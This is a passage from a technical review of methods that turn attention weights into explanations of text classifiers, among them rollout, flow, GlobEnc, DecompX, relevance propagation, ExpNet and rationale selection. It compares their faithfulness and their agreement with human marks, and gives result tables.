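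Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. According to *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a method based on manipulating attention, flow takes too much computation for large language models, and researchers had already run into difficulties with BERT.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. For example, after "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They compared each method's scores with input gradients and with "blank-out", which replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. The table gives mean Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ but are usually larger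 for the same data.

| Task and comparison | Last-layer weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SST-2 with DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the verb-number model, the raw weights of the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, so plotting them would have worked about as well as rollout, despite the apparently large gain from correction. On SST-2, neither correction helped much. Even for verb number, the corrected scores did not always isolate the deciding word. In a sentence beginning "the article on", both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the distracting plural "systems", although the model predicted the verb correctly.

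Rollout makes several assumptions, which Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge. It treats every attended vector as equally large and equally relevant, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks. It also gives the residual connection a fixed half of the weight in each layer, a choice that matters more as layers accumulate. Over twelve layers, the path that stays at one position through the residual connections has a share of $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.0002. If each layer kept 80% of the old state, the share would be about 0.07. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only to describe the rollout calculation, and makes no claim about how the hidden states change.

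Rollout also ignores the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it for image classifiers because it closely follows how the model routes information, but notes that the scores are the same whichever class ranks highest. In language models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so both rollout and flow favour the beginning of the input. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for this. In AtMan's question-answering test on such a model, an adapted version of rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

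### Adding residual connections and normalisation

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, combine the two ideas. They build a table for each layer from vector lengths instead of weights, and multiply the tables as in rollout. They also replace the fixed half for the residual connection with the vector it really carries. The contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ becomes

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) + \mathbf{1}[i = j]\, x_i$$

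where $h$ runs over the heads and the last term adds the old state to a position's contribution to itself.

Layer normalisation, which comes next, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so this step isn't linear. For a particular text, however, the standard deviation is a known number, so one can divide each position's contribution by it. The normalised contributions still add up to the normalised state, apart from a learned constant.

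Modarressi and colleagues tested these additions on BERT classifiers for SST-2, MNLI (an inference dataset) and HateXplain (social media posts labelled for hate speech). They compared the resulting scores with gradient × input, which multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient, entry by entry, and takes the length of the result. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation after combining all layers.

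| What the layer tables contain | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights averaged with the identity (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights with a measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths with the residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, after the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
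| The same, after both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On SST-2, standard rollout tended to rank words in the opposite order to gradient × input. The residual vector made a large difference because it is usually much bigger than rollout assumes. Modarressi and colleagues cite later work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a state mostly kept its old content within a layer. The small shares that Brunner and colleagues found need not conflict with this, because the two calculations treat context differently. Brunner and colleagues added up the sizes of all the other tokens' effects, while Kobayashi and colleagues added the effects together first and then measured the size of the sum, so opposite effects cancelled.

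The collapse after the first normalisation shows that including more of the model in the correction doesn't always improve the score. In each layer, a few entries have extreme learned multipliers, and the extremes in the two normalisation steps tend to oppose each other. Including only the first step therefore inflates contributions that the model soon shrinks again.

GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because the network's activation function isn't linear. The correlation of 0.77 that Modarressi and colleagues found between GlobEnc and gradient × input is weak evidence for GlobEnc unless gradient × input is a trustworthy measure of each word's influence on the whole decision. If it is, one could compute it directly instead. GlobEnc is still useful for estimating how much each word contributes to the states at every other position.

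### Following each word to the class scores

Reducing each contribution to its length after every layer discards its direction, which the output of later layers may depend on. Suppose "good" contributes (2, 0) to a state and "film" contributes (0, 2). The lengths are equal, so each word gets half the credit. If the next layer uses only the first entry, everything it passes on comes from "good", but a method that multiplies tables of lengths still gives "film" half the credit.

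Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each input word throughout the model. They write the state at position $i$ as a sum of parts, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$, where $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part that comes from word $k$. An attention layer sends the parts on without combining them:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h \, x_{j \leftarrow k} W^h$$

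where $W^h$ combines the head's value matrix and output projection. The attention weights stay at the values they had for this text, so a word gets no credit for changing them. In the terms of the product rule for the simple classifier, this covers the sum in which the words change the hidden states and omits the one in which they change the weights.

For the feed-forward network, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the function's actual input and output. If the input was 2 and the output 1.8, each word's part of the input is multiplied by 0.9. The parts then add up to the correct output, but the way credit is divided among the words can be misleading. If a function turns negative numbers into zero and two words contribute 3 and −4, the total is −1 and the output is 0. Both words then receive zero credit, even though the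 output would have been 3 without the second word.

The model also adds learned constants, called biases, which don't come from any word. DecompX divides each constant among the words in proportion to how strongly their parts align with it, counting positive and negative alignment equally. This division is a convention that makes the words' contributions add up to the total. Leaving the constants out barely changed the results of removal tests, but it made it harder to tell which words counted for or against a class and gave separators disproportionate scores.

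Finally, the parts of the CLS state pass through the classification head, which produces a contribution from each word to the score of each class $c$:

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

These contributions can be positive or negative. In an MNLI example that the classifier labelled as entailment, GlobEnc and a similar method, ALTI, highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that those words mattered for the contradiction score and had little to do with the predicted label. When Modarressi and colleagues removed one component of DecompX at a time, removing the classification head worsened its results more than removing the feed-forward networks or the biases.

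### Gradients and relevance propagation

A more direct way to relate attention weights to the class is to multiply each weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. Serrano and Smith used this product to rank hidden states. In a simple two-class classifier, the product amounts to each state's contribution to the logit.

In the earlier review "an awful film", these contributions are −0.15, −0.36 and −1.47, so "film" still ranks first, although all the evidence came from "awful". Multiplying by the gradient corrects for the vector that the weight multiplies, but not for the mixing in that vector.

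Relevance propagation deals with the mixing by starting from the output and working backwards. In its simplest form, each step divides a score among the quantities that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same. For "an awful film" the calculation is as follows:

1. The logit is −1.98.
2. The three hidden states contributed −0.15, −0.36 and −1.47, so they receive those amounts.
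3. The encoder computed the state at "film" as 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 0. All of its −1.47 therefore passes to "awful", and the same happens to the other two amounts.
4. "Awful" ends with −1.98 and the other words with 0.

This is the correct answer for a classifier with fixed weights and a linear encoder. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps, and someone has to choose rules for them. For example, when a weight multiplies a vector, both depend on the words, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore treat the conservation rule as one of the assumptions that define a method and recommend stating it with the results. They also note that a common form of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input in networks that have no biases and use the activation function just described,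 which turns negative numbers into zero.

Mondal and Jagtap describe a version by Chefer and colleagues for image transformers, with rules for residual connections and activation functions. In a picture of two dogs, it singled out the dog from the class in question, whereas rollout also highlighted unrelated regions. Text has no equally convenient check, because the evidence for two classes can lie in the same words.

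### When a score is no longer an attention weight

An attention weight of 0.2 means that the model multiplied a vector by 0.2 when it formed a sum. Corrected scores don't have this meaning, so strictly speaking they are no longer attention weights, even after one correction. The length of a weighted vector can exceed 1, and rollout's 0.63 for "awful" doesn't appear anywhere in the classifier's computation, although rollout scores, like attention weights, are never negative and add up to 1.

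Rollout and flow depend only on the attention weights, so they are still summaries of attention. Methods that also use the value vectors can produce different heatmaps for two classifiers with identical attention weights. DecompX, gradients and relevance propagation can produce a different heatmap for each class in a single classifier, and the colours show how the class score is divided among the input words.

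Good test results for DecompX or for weights multiplied by gradients cannot justify a heatmap of raw weights, because these methods compute different quantities. A display of either quantity should name the method that produced it.

### Attention as one ingredient

Two recent methods use attention weights as raw material. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* begins with a table of weights multiplied by gradients and averaged over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

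$$M_c = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l,h} A^{lh} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(G_c^{lh}\big)$$

Here $A^{lh}$ contains the weights of one head, $G_c^{lh}$ contains the derivatives of the score for class $c$ with respect to those weights, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. ReLU sets negative derivatives to zero, so words that count against the class look the same as words that don't matter. The formula comes from Grad-SAM, an earlier method that adds up all the entries related to a word.

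The 2025 paper turns this table into a cooperative game in which the words are the players. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a group's value by joining, over all possible groups. In the version that performed best on most tests, a group's value is the sum of its words' entries in the CLS row of $M_c$. A word therefore adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its own entry. The paper acknowledges that the game only rescales the original values. The useful decision was to use only the CLS row of the table.

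Other versions of the game score pairs of words by how strongly they attend to each other. These do use the game to combine information, but they generally performed worse than the CLS version. All versions assume that attention carries most of the information behind the decision. The paper suggests that this assumption is probably why their scores often differed from Shapley values computed on the classifier's own output.

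ExpNet replaces the formula with a small neural network. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, describes each token by 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from CLS to the token and one from the token to CLS in each of the twelve heads. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and converts these weights into a probability that the token is important.

ExpNet is trained to predict the words that people mark as justifying a label. HateXplain includes these marks. For SST-2 and for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts. Mihaila used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. He tested ExpNet on each dataset after training it on the other two, to see whether the patterns carry over to a new task.

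This makes ExpNet's scores plausible by design. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative because it mentions a particular director, and happens to be right. People would mark the word "awful" in the review, so ExpNet would learn to highlight "awful" and leave out the director's name, which the classifier relied on. The training never measures how a word affects the classifier's output. Mihaila considers agreement with human marks the better standard for high-stakes uses because removal tests create unnatural texts. But Jacovi and Goldberg warned about explanations that match people's expectations regardless of what the model did.

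### Results on text classification

The most recent comparison is Mihaila's own. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the marked words in the test texts.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| GAE (attention gradients with relevance rules) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
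| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet leads on all three datasets, as one might expect of the only method trained on human marks. Part of its lead comes from the cut-off. ExpNet could mark any number of tokens, but the established methods had to mark a fixed number, 15 on CoLA. Their CoLA scores are all close together and below random marking, which suggests that the cut-off mattered more there than the ranking. On a measure that needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain. It is also unclear how the test marks for SST-2 and CoLA were made. Mihaila states that two people annotated them independently, but in his appendix he describes these people as verifying marks made by the language model.

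Rollout's result on SST-2 is more informative. Rollout agreed with people only about half as well as random marking did, and in GlobEnc's earlier experiments on the same task, it correlated negatively with gradient × input. Rollout of raw weights therefore does poorly by two quite different standards on BERT classifiers of short reviews.

The 2025 paper tested faithfulness by masking words. Its comprehensiveness score measures how far the probability of the class falls when the most important 10%, 20% and 50% of the words are masked, so a higher score means greater faithfulness.

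| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention weights from CLS | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Weights from CLS × gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

SHAP approximates Shapley values by running the classifier on many masked versions of the text. The weights multiplied by gradients need only one forward and one backward pass, and they came close to SHAP or beat it on two of the three datasets. When the test kept the top words and masked the rest, SHAP did better on IMDB and AG News, and the two were about equal on SST-2. Raw weights from CLS beat random scores throughout, so they contain some information about influence. Multiplying them by the gradients raised comprehensiveness by 66% to 77%.

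The comparison probably understates how well SHAP performs. The paper ranked words by the absolute size of their scores, so SHAP's top words could include some that counted against the predicted class, and masking those words raises that class's probability. ReLU had already removed such words from the attention-based scores.

The DecompX experiments of 2023 have the opposite bias. Modarressi and colleagues masked increasing shares of the highest-ranked tokens in BERT classifiers and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. Here too, a higher score indicates a better ranking.

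| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads by a wide margin. When the SST-2 classifier was given only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, it lost 2.64 points of accuracy, compared with 7.34 for the next-best method based on vectors. But DecompX was the only method in the table with signed scores, though the gradient methods could have had signs too if Modarressi and colleagues had not reduced each token's gradients to a length. Signs that show which words support the predicted class are an advantage in a test that masks words to lower that class's probability, so it is unclear how much of DecompX's lead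 comes from the signs and how much from following the vectors. In another of the paper's experiments, which left out the classification head and therefore the signs, keeping the vectors separate still worked better than reducing them to lengths and multiplying tables.

On SST-2, GlobEnc and gradient × input correlate at 0.77 and score almost the same under masking, at 0.307 and 0.310. GlobEnc had looked better than it was because it agreed closely with a weak measure. DecompX's 0.627 on SST-2 can't be compared with the 0.227 for weights multiplied by gradients, because the masking scores come from different formulas and neither of the later comparisons includes DecompX. Someone choosing between those two methods would have to run both on their own classifier with the same masks and the same treatment of signs.

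## Building a classifier whose weights follow its words

A developer can build the classifier so that each attention weight applies to its own word, instead of correcting the weights afterwards. Several designs attempt this, and they differ in how many words can affect the vector that each weight multiplies.

| Design | Words that can enter the vector at position $i$ | What determines the weight or selection |
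|---|---|---|
| No encoder | Word $i$ only | A score from each word alone, then softmax |
| Weights from context, applied to embeddings | Word $i$ only | A recurrent network over the text |
| Short windows | Word $i$ and a few neighbours | A score from each window, then softmax |
| Recurrent encoder with extra training goals | Any word the encoder has read | A score from each hidden state, then softmax |
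| Word selection before encoding | Any selected word | A recurrent network over the text |

In every design, changing one word can alter another word's weight or whether that word is selected. Even the strictest design therefore removes only the mixing described by the product rule, and a word can still have an effect through the other words' weights.

### No encoder

Without an encoder, the hidden state $h_i$ is the embedding $e_i$, and word $i$ contributes exactly $\alpha_i \, \theta \cdot e_i$ to the logit. Take the review "dull but charming", where positive numbers support the positive class:

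| Word | Attention weight | $\theta \cdot e_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| charming | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The logit is 0.2, so the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.55. A heatmap of the weights would make "dull" darkest, although "dull" counted against the decision. A display of the contributions would put "charming" first and show "dull" in a different colour. Computing the contributions takes only one multiplication per word, so there is little reason to show the weights alone for such a classifier.

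A word's contribution still differs from the effect of deleting the word. Without "dull", softmax rescales the other weights to 0.2 and 0.8, and the logit rises to 2.4. The change of 2.2 is more than twice the contribution, because most of the freed weight goes to "charming".

Leaving out the recurrent encoder lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In Serrano and Smith's single-layer classifiers, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon, with the losses on IMDB and Yelp in between. Serrano and Smith suggest that the loss is largest on Amazon because, without an encoder, the embeddings themselves have to encode the decision, and Amazon has more than twice as many documents per distinct word as any other dataset they used.

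On two-class tasks, Mohankumar and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM with a network that ignores context. The LSTM scored only 0.3 points higher on anemia type and 1.2 higher on IMDB, but 5.9 higher on Amazon and 6.9 higher on diabetes.

In return, the weights agree much better with word influence, as Jain and Wallace's rank correlations showed. None of the other designs has such direct evidence across so many datasets.

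### Weight on the wrong part of the input

A classifier can keep the parts of its input separate and still learn to put weight on irrelevant parts. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied this with a task in which one part of the input determines the label and the rest is background. Their network scores each part alone, averages the parts using softmax weights, and classifies the average. They counted how often the part that determines the label received the highest score.

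In their main experiment, each input consisted of nine small images, and the label was the class of the only one that showed a car, a plane or a bird. The network classified 95.0% of the inputs correctly but gave the highest score to the right image in only 79.8%. Pandey and colleagues describe three ways in which this can happen:

- The network treats one class as background and recognises it by the absence of the others.
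- The scoring function is too simple to separate relevant parts from background, and the classification layers compensate.
- The classification layers are powerful enough to find the label in an evenly weighted average, so training never has to improve the weights.

These experiments used images and synthetic points, and a text rarely has a single decisive word. But the network computes its output in much the same way as a text classifier without an encoder, so such classifiers could fail in the same ways. A classifier that sorts news into sport, business and world might learn to detect only sports and business terms. A world story would contain neither, so the weight would fall on ordinary words. The heatmap might correctly show how much weight each word had in the average, but the highlighted words would not be evidence of world news.

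Pandey and colleagues' measure checks whether the network attends to the part of the input that defines the label. This is not quite a test of faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap has to show what the network used, even if that was background.

They also replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The share of inputs with the highest score on the right image rose to 91.4%, and accuracy stayed about the same at 95.8%. But when the network averaged vectors from a hidden layer instead of the images, sparsemax reached 85.5% and softmax 86.2%. These results are too inconsistent to recommend sparsemax for text.

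A different remedy relaxes the rule that weights must add up to 1. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, multiply each weighted vector by a learned gate $g_i$ and don't rescale the results:

$$z = \sum_i g_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad 0.05 \le g_i \le 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that the attention weight multiplies. The gate depends on both the item and the current query. In an experiment on choosing passages that support the answer to a question, the average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distracting ones. The share of unsupported choices fell only from 22.7% to 22.2%.

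The items in that experiment were whole passages, so it shows little about words. In a text classifier without an encoder, the same gate would make a word's contribution $g_i \alpha_i \, \theta \cdot e_i$. The attention weight would be even less informative by itself, because a word with a weight of 0.6 could have a gate of 0.05.

### Context in the weights only

A classifier can use context to choose its weights and still apply them to vectors that each come from one word. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduces such a model for medical records. Its input is a sequence of visits to a doctor, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The vector $v_j$ of visit $j$ is the sum of the embeddings of its codes, so it contains nothing from other visits.

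Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ with entries between −1 and 1, which scales each entry of $v_j$ separately. The model computes its output from

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Since $c$ is a sum over codes, the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ is

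$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j \, W (\beta_j \odot w_k) \, x_{jk}$$

where $W$ is the matrix of the output layer, $w_k$ is the embedding of the code, and $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the code appears in that visit and 0 otherwise. For a text, each visit would be one word, and the contribution would be $\alpha_i \, \theta \cdot (\beta_i \odot e_i)$.

Choi and colleagues trained the model to predict heart failure from 18 months of records. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it, was 0.8705. An ordinary recurrent network scored 0.8706, and logistic regression on counts of codes scored 0.7900. Keeping context out of the visit vectors had essentially no effect on AUC for this task.

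Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test is a rough equivalent for text. When their model without context used an LSTM classifier's attention weights, its F1 was within 0.022 of the LSTM classifier's on all four datasets.

The vector $\beta_i$ also lets context reverse a word's effect, which an attention weight alone cannot do. Suppose a text version has networks that read in both directions, and each embedding is a single number. In "not good", "good" has an embedding of 2, a weight of 0.7 and a $\beta$ of −0.8, while "not" has an embedding of 0. With $\theta = 1$, "good" contributes $0.7 \times (-0.8) \times 2 = -1.12$ and "not" contributes 0. If replacing "not" with "very" changes the $\beta$ of "good" to 0.9 and leaves every other number the same, "good" contributes 1.26. The logit rises by 2.38, although "not" and "very" both contribute 0.

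The contribution formula misses this effect because it holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. Changing one input can change both at other positions, since recurrent networks compute them from many inputs and softmax makes the $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. Choi and colleagues added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to one patient's record. The drugs made negative contributions, and the contributions of irregular heartbeat and heart valve disease in the last visit also fell. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%.

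They also reversed the order of that patient's visits, which lowered the risk to 9.0%. The visit vectors don't depend on order, so the whole difference came from $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a heatmap of $\alpha$ would show only part of it. These examples illustrate the contributions for a single patient, but they don't test how well $\alpha$ ranks the inputs by influence.

### Short windows

A convolutional encoder mixes information between words, but only over a limited distance. With Serrano and Smith's windows of three and five words, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower than with the recurrent encoder. Using no encoder lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on Amazon and 3.2 on Yahoo Answers, and the windows recovered 4.2 and 0.8 of those points. The windows help most when nearby words change each other's meaning, as in "not good".

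A heatmap of such a classifier should show phrases. If the largest weight in "not good at all" is at "at", the hidden state there can include "not" and "good", which are both within two positions. The heatmap should mark the whole window because the weight can apply to any word in it, and marking only "at" would suggest a precision that the weight doesn't have.

Serrano and Smith measured the benefit on hidden states. When they removed states in order, decisions flipped much sooner than with a recurrent encoder. The state with the largest weight still often wasn't the most influential, especially on Amazon, so a display for this design should show $\alpha_i \, \theta \cdot h_i$ for each window instead of the weight.

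### Training states to stay close to their words

Developers who want to keep a recurrent encoder can change what it learns. Tutek and Šnajder tried four modifications of an LSTM classifier:

- Concatenation appends each word's embedding to its hidden state.
- A residual connection adds the embedding to the hidden state.
- Tying adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the two.
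- Masked-word training hides 15% of the words and has the encoder predict them while it also learns to classify.

The tying penalty is

$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \| h_i - e_i \|^2$$

where $\delta$ sets its strength. If the penalty were zero, every hidden state would equal its embedding and the encoder would do nothing. Tying is therefore a compromise between a recurrent encoder and none.

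The table gives F1 scores in percent for classifiers with additive attention and the points they lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights.

| Data | F1, ordinary | F1, tying | F1, masked words | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss, tying | Loss, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
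| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying reduced performance by at most 1.2 points and made the classifier depend much more on where its attention weights fall. It also brought neutral words closer to neutral. The average probability from a single hidden state fell from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.625 to 0.533 on IMDB.

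The two simplest modifications had less effect. Concatenation hardly changed the loss from shuffling, except on 20 Newsgroups. The residual connection gave hidden states far more information about their own words, but on SST the average probability from a single state fell only from 0.712 to 0.685, while with tying it was 0.586. This makes sense because a state has to be free of other words' evidence as well as containing its own word, and adding the embedding doesn't stop the encoder from copying evidence to other positions.

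These results are indirect evidence for a heatmap. Tutek and Šnajder did not compare the weights with gradients or leave-one-out, and a classifier can be sensitive to shuffled weights even if its evidence is one position away from the right word. They say their methods are not foolproof and recommend tests on texts in which people have marked the relevant words. Those tests would assess plausibility, so a developer would still need to measure influence.

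The benefit of tying may also shrink in deeper encoders. In preliminary experiments on IMDB, shuffling lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer and by 1.4 with three. With tying, it lowered the score by 43.3 points with one layer and by 21.3 with three.

### Training states to differ from one another

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make the hidden states of a text point in different directions. Their "diversity" LSTM adds the conicity of the hidden states to the training loss, multiplied by 0.5 for most datasets. Their "orthogonal" LSTM imposes a stricter rule. It first computes a provisional state $\hat{h}_i$ and then removes the part that points along the sum $s_i$ of all earlier states:

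$$h_i = \hat{h}_i - \frac{\hat{h}_i \cdot s_i}{s_i \cdot s_i} \, s_i$$

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Diversity | Orthogonal | No context | Conicity, ordinary | Diversity | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
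| Anemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The diversity LSTM lost at most 1.8 points and gained 1.6 on anemia. On Yelp and Amazon, it was clearly more accurate than the network without context. On SST and IMDB, it was barely more accurate, so a developer could drop the encoder there and get simpler weights.

Mohankumar and colleagues report that the new weights correlate better with gradient-based measures of word importance. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, adds that fewer words were extracted as reasons for a decision. People preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmaps to the ordinary ones for 72.3% of the Yelp samples, but this is evidence only that the heatmaps are plausible to people.

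Hidden states can differ from one another and still contain the wrong words. Suppose an encoder moves every embedding one position to the right, so the state at "film" in "an awful film" contains only "awful". The states differ from one another exactly as much as the embeddings do, and their conicity is the same because conicity ignores order. But the heatmap now shows each weight under the word after the one it applies to.

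The orthogonal LSTM adds another way for earlier words to affect a state. Suppose the provisional state at "film" is (2, 0) and the output layer uses only the second entry, so $\theta = (0, 1)$. If the earlier states add up to (1, 1), the formula subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), which gives a logit of −1. If they add up to (1, −1), it subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1), which gives a logit of 1. The earlier words therefore determine which class the state at "film" supports, even though the provisional state is the same in both cases.

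In both LSTMs, each state still depends on earlier words through the recurrent connections, so lower conicity doesn't show that the weights are on the right words.

### Selecting words before encoding them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, put the choice of words ahead of the encoder. One network, the generator, reads the whole text and marks each word with $m_i = 1$ (keep) or $m_i = 0$ (drop). A second network encodes only the kept words, called the rationale, and makes the prediction. Training minimises

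$$\| \hat{y} - y \|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i | m_i - m_{i-1} |$$

where $y$ is the correct rating. The term with $\lambda_1$ keeps the selection short, and the term with $\lambda_2$ favours whole phrases over scattered words. The developer can accept a larger prediction error for a shorter rationale by raising $\lambda_1$, so the accuracy cost depends on how short the selection has to be.

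Lei and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 reviews, people had marked the sentences that discuss each aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences marked for the relevant aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, each word chosen separately | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
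| Generator, choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The comparison measures agreement with people, not how the prediction changes when a selected word is removed. The rationale also doesn't rank the selected words, because a recurrent encoder mixes them again.

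The design guarantees that the second network never receives a dropped word, but dropped words can still influence the prediction because the generator reads them. Suppose the generator keeps "film" in negative reviews and "an" in positive ones. It then passes only "film" from "an awful film" to the second network, which can learn that "film" alone means negative. The prediction is correct and the rationale is as short as possible, but the rationale leaves out "awful", the word that determined the prediction.

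The training loss does not prevent such a code. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the usual training as cooperative, with both networks adjusted to make the prediction informative, and a code is one way to cooperate. The high percentages on beer reviews rule out a code that uses words from irrelevant sentences, but not one that depends on which words the generator keeps within the relevant sentence.

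A developer can look for a code by giving the rationales to a classifier trained separately on full texts. That classifier has never learned the code, so it could predict almost nothing from "film". Low accuracy would suggest a code, though it could also occur because the rationales are unnaturally short. A stricter solution is for the generator to decide whether to keep each word based on that word alone. A dropped word then couldn't have any influence, but the generator would have to either keep "film" in every review or drop it from every review.

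### Exact contributions from a transformer

*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) describes a transformer that still mixes information between words but allows their contributions to its output to be computed exactly. It replaces softmax with squared products of queries and keys, divided by their sum, and uses similar squared or multiplied quantities in the rest of the model. If the divisors are held at their values for the given text, each class probability is a polynomial in the strengths with which the words enter the model. Integrated Gradients can then be computed without approximation, and the contributions add up to the class probability minus the probability that the class would get with no information (about one third for three classes).

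Unlike RETAIN's formula, which holds the weights fixed, this one fixes only the divisors, so it includes part of each word's effect on the weights. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which people marked words as reasons, the model was 77.5% accurate, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 77.8% for a model that ignores word order.

Deleting the word with the largest contribution changed the answer for 44% of the pairs, compared with 31% to 32% for Integrated Gradients in the ordinary transformer. In 53% of the pairs, there was at least one word whose deletion changed the answer. But the simpler gradient × input did about as well, both in the new model, at 43%, and in the model without word order. Leave-one-out did better than any of them. So an exact sum doesn't guarantee the best ranking of words. On this dataset, the much simpler model without word order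 was equally accurate and gave an equally useful ranking.

Tongloy and colleagues also examined their transformer's attention weights, which matched the marked words about as well as the exact contributions did but explained the model's answers less well.

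## Choosing a measure of word influence and reporting it

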